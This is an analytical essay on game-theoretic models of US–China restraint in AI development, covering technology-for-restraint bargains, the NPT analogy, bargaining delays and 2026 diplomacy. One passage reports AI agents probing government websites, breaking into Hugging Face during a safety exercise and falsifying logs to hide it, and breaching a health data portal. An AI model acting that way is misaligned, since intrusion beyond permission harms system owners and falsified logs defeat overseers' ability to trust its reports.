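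A joint project would give both states a share in the most advanced systems. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists several versions, including a Multinational AGI Consortium. The benefits would grow as AI became more valuable, but each side's scientists would learn how to build the project's systems, and the host country could seize the equipment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* compares such schemes to American plans after the Second World War for international control of atomic energy, and expects some of the same obstacles. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours a partnership between the United States and its allies. This would avoid sharing with a rival but would not reward China for restraint.

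A share of AI revenue grows with that revenue by definition, and equity could work the same way. *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* (Zhang, 2026) discusses reports that the Chinese and US governments are considering stakes in their own leading AI companies. A government that owned such stakes could pledge some of the income to its rival.

To remove the incentive to race, the winner might have to give the loser a very large share of the prize. The one-round model by Abraham and colleagues is a prisoner's dilemma when the prize is 20, second place is worth 2 and the shared danger is 2. If the winner had to hand over 4, the gap between first and second place would shrink from 18 to 10, and a country would gain nothing by racing alone. If the prize were 200 and the other values stayed the same, the winner would have to hand over 94, or 47 per cent. The winner would also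 have to keep that promise after a victory that might leave nobody able to enforce it.

### What a state keeps after a breach

The giver can stop future benefits but usually can't take back what it has already delivered. Suppose the trailing state receives a benefit worth 1 in round 1, 2 in round 2, 3 in round 3 and so on, in addition to the flat surplus of 2. If the benefit is access that the giver can cut off, the trailing state forfeits 288 by breaching in round 20. If the benefit is knowledge, with one new unit delivered each round, the trailing state keeps the units it has already received, so it forfeits only 108 by breaching, however long the agreement has lasted.

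Knowledge can also make racing alone more attractive. The table again assumes that the temptation starts at 2 and grows by 10 per cent a round.

| What the trailing state receives | Last round in which it passes the test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 |
| Access that the giver can cut off | 60 |
| Knowledge that does not help it race | 41 |
| Knowledge, each unit of which adds 2 to the temptation | 32 |
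| Knowledge, each unit of which adds 4 to the temptation | 22 |

In the last row, the transfers make the agreement fail one round earlier than if the leader had shared nothing. The technology a rival most wants is likely to be what would help it most in a race, so the leader can't solve this problem just by sharing more.

Fast progress makes it easier to withhold a benefit, because old technology loses value. Suppose an agreement has long delivered the same amount of knowledge each round, and knowledge loses 10 per cent of its value every round. At δ = 0.9, a state that breaches forfeits 53 per cent of the benefits it would have received. If knowledge instead loses half its value every round, the state forfeits 91 per cent. A leader could therefore safely share a finished model that will soon be out of date, but should be more careful with training methods, which might stay useful for longer.

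The recipient also takes a risk, because it may close laboratories or move its researchers to other work in return for a benefit that the leader then withdraws. Dennis and colleagues warn that this could leave a country more vulnerable than it was before the deal.

### Technology in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a bargain in which a trailing state stops its research and the leader shares some of its technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities and helps countries use nuclear power safely.

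In the model, two states play for an unlimited number of rounds. Each round, a state can pay to do research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery has a fixed chance of leading to transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. From then on, the winner gains something and the loser loses something every round. Both states also earn ordinary income from their knowledge, before and after the breakthrough. They split the income from shared knowledge, and the leader keeps all the income from knowledge that only it has.

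Under the bargain, the trailing state does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the trailing state starts research, both return permanently to racing. The leader gains because it is certain to win, and the trailing state gains because it receives technology without doing research. Both suffer fewer accidents, since only one is experimenting.

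Whether the two states will agree not to race depends on how far one trails the other. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a researching state makes a discovery in 40 per cent of rounds, and a tenth of discoveries lead to the breakthrough. After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 a round and the loser loses 4. If the trailing state is one discovery behind, it would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather race, because it will probably win anyway. They can agree only when the gap is two discoveries. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

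If losing the race lowers a state's payoff by only 1 a round instead of 4, the bargain fails whatever the gap between the two states. The trailing state would still accept, but the leader no longer fears losing enough to share. A more valuable breakthrough makes losing worse, so it can make the bargain possible. Growth in ordinary AI income has the opposite effect, because a leader that shares a discovery gives up half of what it would have earned from it. Above some level of income, the bargain fails at every gap.

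How growing stakes affect a dividend depends partly on why AI becomes more valuable. A leader has more reason to share if the value grows mainly because of what the final breakthrough would bring, and less if it grows mainly because AI is a source of profit and everyday military advantage.

Sharing technology can work where paying cash does not. Under a cash deal, each discovery by the leader widens the gap, so the leader has less to fear from a race and will pay less. If the trailing state would eventually be too far behind for racing to be worthwhile, the leader can then stop paying. The trailing state foresees this and would start racing before that point, so the leader would stop paying earlier still, and the same reasoning repeats until the deal fails. Shared technology keeps the trailing state strong enough to punish a leader that breaks its promise, though that strength also makes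 the trailing state more dangerous.

Stafford and Trager also found that the bargain can hold even when monitoring is poor. If the trailing state can research in secret, it sometimes gains by cheating, but not if the breakthrough is likely to be far off or if accidents are frequent or damaging. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it can agree to hand one over at fixed intervals. That agreement can collapse through bad luck, because a leader that has discovered nothing looks the same as one that is cheating.

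However, the bargain restrains only the trailing state. The leader continues until it reaches the breakthrough, after which neither state can act. The trailing state receives ordinary technology and the income from it until then, but suffers the harm of losing in every round afterwards. It accepts because it thinks it would probably have lost anyway. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and a government only seven months behind may not think it has lost.

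### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Stafford and Trager compare their bargain to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of weapons technology, but other governments objected that this would permanently divide the world into countries with and without nuclear weapons. The superpowers then revised the draft, and the final treaty commits its members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

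The treaty's role in that outcome is disputed. Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, argues that the United States didn't commit to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and was willing to share technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. American protection also gave several allies less reason to want a bomb. Some studies have found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, which is the danger described in the last rows of the table above. One of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. Civilian nuclear help became a dividend in the full sense after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and most major suppliers began requiring customers to join non-proliferation agreements before receiving it.

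The comparison is weaker for the United States and China. In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union were on the same side of the bargain, and neither asked the other to give up its nuclear weapons in exchange for help with power stations. A deal that traded technology for restraint on AI would put China in the position of the countries without the bomb.

### Other countries and the rival

Most recent proposals would reward other countries for joining an agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes benefit-sharing as a way to attract states that are not at the forefront of AI, and discusses trade restrictions on states without a safety certificate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let only members own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, while preserving access to current,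 safe AI applications. This restriction could be a strong incentive to join for a country that imports all its chips, but it is a weaker one for China, which makes some of its own and whose membership the agreement needs.

Dennis and colleagues think the United States might offer limited benefits even to a competitor, to reassure it that its basic economic and security interests were safe, but that this would be politically harder and riskier. They also warn that sharing technology could encourage a trailing state to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. In the model in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), when the rivals are only moderately hostile, the trailing state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so a transfer that closed the gap could remove its reason for caution.

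American opposition to a deal with China is strong. Carnegie Endowment (2026) published an argument that Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which it would relax export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. At the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who wanted the export controls lifted. Brookings recommends that new talks keep export controls and access to American models off the agenda. That might make the talks easier, but it would remove the two benefits that China probably wants most.

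Some people in the industry are more open to including China. In May 2026, OpenAI executive Chris Lehane said the company would support a US-led global AI body with China as a member (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). Membership would be worth more to Beijing if it came with technology, but a US-led body could withdraw that technology for reasons unrelated to AI. Dennis and colleagues list this kind of coercion among the main problems with benefit-sharing. They add that sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI anyway. Chinese companies already release capable models that anyone can run.

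The form of the reward also matters. In the race model by Han and colleagues, safe developers can give up some of their own speed to help other safe developers go faster. In several scenarios, this speeds up development while keeping it safe, and it avoids the excessive slowing of innovation that punishment can cause. This kind of reward suits an agreement about safety standards, but two governments trying to slow AI down would defeat their purpose by rewarding each other with faster progress.

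The prospect of a reward could also encourage racing before any agreement exists. In Stafford and Trager's example, the leader makes an offer to a state two discoveries behind but not to one three behind. A government that expected such a deal would have reason to speed up until its rival was willing to reward it for stopping.

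## What repeated-game models miss about the United States and China

Inspections, bonds and shared technology can all support a bargain, but the United States and China have not made one. As of December 2026, their governments talk to each other about AI, but neither has promised to develop it more slowly or to stop at any level, so there is no reciprocal restraint for a repeated-game model to explain. The models can still help predict whether a future agreement would last, if their assumptions fit the two countries well enough.

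### What the two governments have agreed

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Xi and Donald Trump agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House described the same two steps but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

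The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. No written statement from the summit included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In its summary, the Chinese foreign ministry called for AI to stay under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reported. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

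Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, chaired the dialogue's first round in September. The two sides scheduled the next for 27 November, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported, and prepared it through their trade-talk channels. It is unclear what, if anything, that round achieved. Bessent had expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Even a successful comparison would have left development unrestricted. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the same article, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

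The two countries kept competing in the meantime. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times.

A state gives up almost nothing by answering a telephone or comparing tests, so it has little temptation to stop. Both governments' agreement to do these things is weak evidence of whether either would accept a limit that required a sacrifice.

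### Companies, cabinets and presidents

The models treat each country as one player, but companies do most AI development, and some have held back on their own. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. It said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition that didn't depend on what rivals did. A company might pause for this reason even if no agreement between rivals would hold, so the pause is poor evidence that two governments could sustain one.

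Companies can also break an agreement that their government means to keep. VOA reported that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

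Suppose that each round brings a 5 per cent chance, in each country, of a company breaching against its government's wishes, and that the rival responds with the grim trigger. The agreement then has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving each round. In the example with δ = 0.9 and a surplus of 2, future restraint is worth 8.7 instead of 18, and a temptation growing by 50 per cent a round exceeds that value in round 4 instead of round 6, so restraint fails sooner. The logic of the model is the same, but the risk of unauthorised breaches strengthens the case for punishments milder than a permanent race.

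Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026) that the US–China AI dialogue next address what developers must do before they release a system. This would be useful groundwork for any limit, because a government cannot credibly promise restraint on behalf of companies it does not control.

The governments are not single players. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent has taken a harder line. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, quotes an economist who says officials in Beijing believe these divisions are driving the latest chip restrictions. If a rival's policy depends on which faction is winning, a threat to retaliate may strengthen the wrong faction.

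Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. Trump has two years left in office. A leader who cared only about results during his own term would be playing a game with a known last round, which can undermine restraint in the earlier rounds too, even though his country will go on dealing with China indefinitely.

### Payoffs that nobody has measured

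No one has measured either government's discount factor or payoffs. Economists could try to infer the discount factor from interest rates, though these reflect lenders' patience rather than a government's. A rate of 4 per cent a year would suggest a δ of 0.96, but a one-in-four chance each year that politics would end the agreement would lower the effective discount factor to 0.72. With a surplus of 2 a year, future restraint is worth 48 in the first case and 5.1 in the second. Nobody knows how likely either president would think it is that an agreement would outlast him.

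Public statements don't settle which game the two countries are playing. According to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times report by Frudd (2026), Trump said in November that "whoever wins SI wins". That suggests a prize so large that racing alone would be the best outcome. But he also told reporters that the technology "may be too super", which suggests a shared danger. Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that would gladly accept a mutual halt could make the same argument, since it would still need to defend itself while the rival raced.

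The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs. This may show that Beijing fears the danger more, or only that China, being in second place, loses less from a general slowdown.

The starting values in a worked example are invented, so the round in which restraint fails cannot be converted into a calendar year. Whatever the starting values are, restraint eventually fails if the temptation keeps growing faster than the surplus and the effective discount factor stays below 1. But whether the temptation is growing faster is unknown, and governments would have to judge it without good data.

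### Disagreement over what counts as a breach

The understanding reached in Shenzhen shows how hard a breach could be to recognise. Neither government has said how it would work in practice or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major. Centrum.cz also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. If one army thought approving the operation was enough and the other thought each strike needed confirming, the second could think the first was cheating.

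It is also unclear what counts as an incident for the incident channel. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the term means a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that there are two broad kinds, accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. The channel's main use may be to tell the two apart. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

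In the example with companies that breach against their government's wishes, suppose that explanations over the channel save the agreement half the time. Future restraint is then worth 11.9 instead of 8.7, and restraint passes the test for one more round. This modest gain depends on each side believing the other's explanations. A government that wanted to cheat could also call its breach an accident, and this would be easier if the two sides had never defined what counts as an accident.

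Vague terms are a bigger problem for schemes that rely on a single drastic punishment, such as destroying data centres, than for a numerical cap on computing power.

### Unequal positions

Trump says the United States leads "by a lot", and Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, agrees that America has the advantage but thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both governments could sincerely hold these beliefs, and such conflicting forecasts make it hard to agree on the ratio between their caps.

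Chinese and American officials have described different aims for AI governance. China wants the United Nations at the centre and says it seeks a relationship with Washington based on respect, fairness and equality, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, its foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groups (曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

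An American lead can make talks easier to start. Chan thinks Trump's confidence gives him more room to approve discussions about AI. But Beijing might see a cap that preserved the lead as permanent second place.

The test for restraint is still valid when the states are unequal, because each has to pass it separately with its own temptation, surplus and patience. The more serious problem is that the test takes the terms of restraint as given, when two unequal states first have to agree on them.

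### Bargaining before enforcement

Fearon made the general argument in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). States that could all gain from cooperating must first settle on one of several possible agreements, and the repeated prisoner's dilemma begins only afterwards. He modelled the first stage as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out for its preferred terms, though the delay hurts both, until one gives way. A long future makes an agreement easier to enforce, because a state that cheats has more to lose, but harder to reach, because the side that gives way must live with the worse terms for longer.

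For example, suppose one possible agreement gives the United States 4 a round and China 2, and the other reverses these payoffs. Both states race and get 1 a round until one gives way. If both give way in the same round, a coin toss decides which agreement they adopt. A state that breaches either agreement gets 5 once, and then both race forever. In one equilibrium, each side gives way with the same probability in every round.

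| δ | Would either agreement hold? | Chance that a given side gives way, per round | Average rounds of racing before agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | No | – | – |
| 0.8 | Yes | 10% | 4 |
| 0.9 | Yes | 5% | 9 |
| 0.99 | Yes | 0.5% | 99 |

At δ = 0.6, the state with the worse terms would breach, so neither state has a reason to hold out for better terms. Above 0.75, both agreements would hold, and more patience lengthens the standoff. At δ = 0.9, each state can expect 20.5 from the standoff, hardly more than the 20 it would get by giving way immediately. An even split agreed at the start would give each 30.

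Growing stakes have the same effect as greater patience. If every payoff grows by 5 per cent a round, the effective discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.945, and the average wait for an agreement rises from 9 rounds to 17. So balanced growth helps sustain an existing agreement but can delay a new one until it is too late to do any good.

A greater shared danger shortens the wait for agreement. If racing yields 0 a round instead of 1, the average wait falls from nine rounds to about four. A smaller difference between the possible agreements also shortens it. If the choice were between 3.2 and 2.8 instead of 4 and 2, the states would agree after less than one round on average. This favours starting with subjects on which neither side could gain much at the other's expense. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes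 linger*, suggested that the two countries might begin with something easy, such as farm trade, and build trust from there.

The United States and China could settle even hard subjects without delay if both were certain which side would hold out indefinitely, because the other would do best to give way at once. But rivals who each think time is on their side are unlikely to share that expectation.

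The present lack of limits looks closer to deadlock, in which at least one side prefers the race, than to a war of attrition. Neither government's account of the September or November summit included a proposed cap that the other could have rejected, and Trump opposes any rule that would "control or stifle" the technology. Fearon's argument would apply if a frightening accident persuaded both governments to prefer restraint. They would then want an agreement more, but if the danger had grown no faster than the value of AI, they might also argue longer about its terms.

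RAND's formal work on the race mostly leaves out the bargaining stage. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the two countries have identical payoffs and only one way of holding back, so they have no terms to dispute. In a piece for Perry World House, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would still deter an invasion. This suggests that the two governments might bargain less stubbornly than his 1998 model implies, because a government that believed it could live with second place could accept worse terms.

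The models' most serious simplification is leaving out bargaining, because including it can reverse a result. Patience and balanced growth favor restraint if the United States and China have already settled the terms, but can work against it if they have not.

### Other countries and other quarrels

Trump suggested in November that no country besides China was close to the United States in AI. If he is right, a two-player model is a fair approximation for limits on training the most advanced systems, since only those two countries could breach them in a way that mattered. The model fits limits on use less well. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Once a company has released a model that anyone can run, neither government can take it back, and an agreement between them does not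 bind the people who have downloaded it.

Other governments also want a say. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes to use Britain's G20 presidency to conclude an AI safety pact at a Manchester summit in November 2027, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. He would need American and Chinese consent. A wider pact might help by supplying neutral inspectors or assessors, but it cannot replace an agreement between the United States and China if they disagree, so the two-country condition still has to hold.

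The assumption that every round is the same game fails for reasons besides growing stakes. Washington and Beijing are also negotiating over tariffs, chips and minerals, and their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Because the AI dialogue runs through the trade talks, a state that breaks an AI agreement could lose trade benefits as well as the other side's restraint, which strengthens the incentive to comply. But a trade dispute could also end the AI talks when neither side has broken a promise about AI. China has already threatened countermeasures against the latest American chip restrictions. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Frequent meetings give them more chances to repair the damage from such disputes, but do not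 help either side detect a secret training run.

### What the models are good for

A critic could fairly object that an analyst who is free to choose G, W and δ can reach any conclusion. The best defence of the models is that they identify which quantities matter, which helps readers spot arguments that rely on the wrong ones.

Trump told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". But the case for restraint depends on how it compares with mutual racing after allowing for danger, not on AI's total value. Suppose AI would be worth 10 to a country in an open race and 8 at a slower pace. If the race carried a 30 per cent chance of losing everything, its expected value would be only 7, so restraint would be better, although a critic could say that it had destroyed 2. With a 10 per cent chance, the race would be worth 9 and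 would be better than restraint.

If the claim that "whoever wins SI wins" is true, the threat of retaliation cannot enforce an agreement near the end of the race, and the two sides would need strong inspections or collateral much earlier. China would also have as much reason to refuse a permanent second place as America has to insist on first. A government that believes the claim therefore cannot consistently expect its rival to accept a frozen gap in return for little.

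Bessent said that the understanding about military decisions has "nothing to do with competition". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an adversary does. An army may gain that speed by taking the human out of the decision, and the gain probably grows as AI improves. Both states would then be increasingly tempted to break the understanding, as they would any other limit. The understanding would be safer if each army wanted humans in charge whatever the other did, as seems to have been true of nuclear weapons in 2024. Asking whether a state would gain by removing the human while its rival kept one is a better test than asking whether the subject sounds competitive.

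The models also help identify what a policy gives up. Trump announced penalties for companies that try to build data centres outside the United States. These would rule out the collateral in Plan A, which requires America to put its new data centres in Mongolia. An agreement would then have to rely on other penalties for cheating or on the value of future cooperation, which is enough only while the temptation to cheat is small.

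Repeated-game models would have missed something important about how Washington and Beijing behave if the two governments kept a burdensome limit for years even though a secret breach became more rewarding, detection got no faster, and neither side had anything else to lose.
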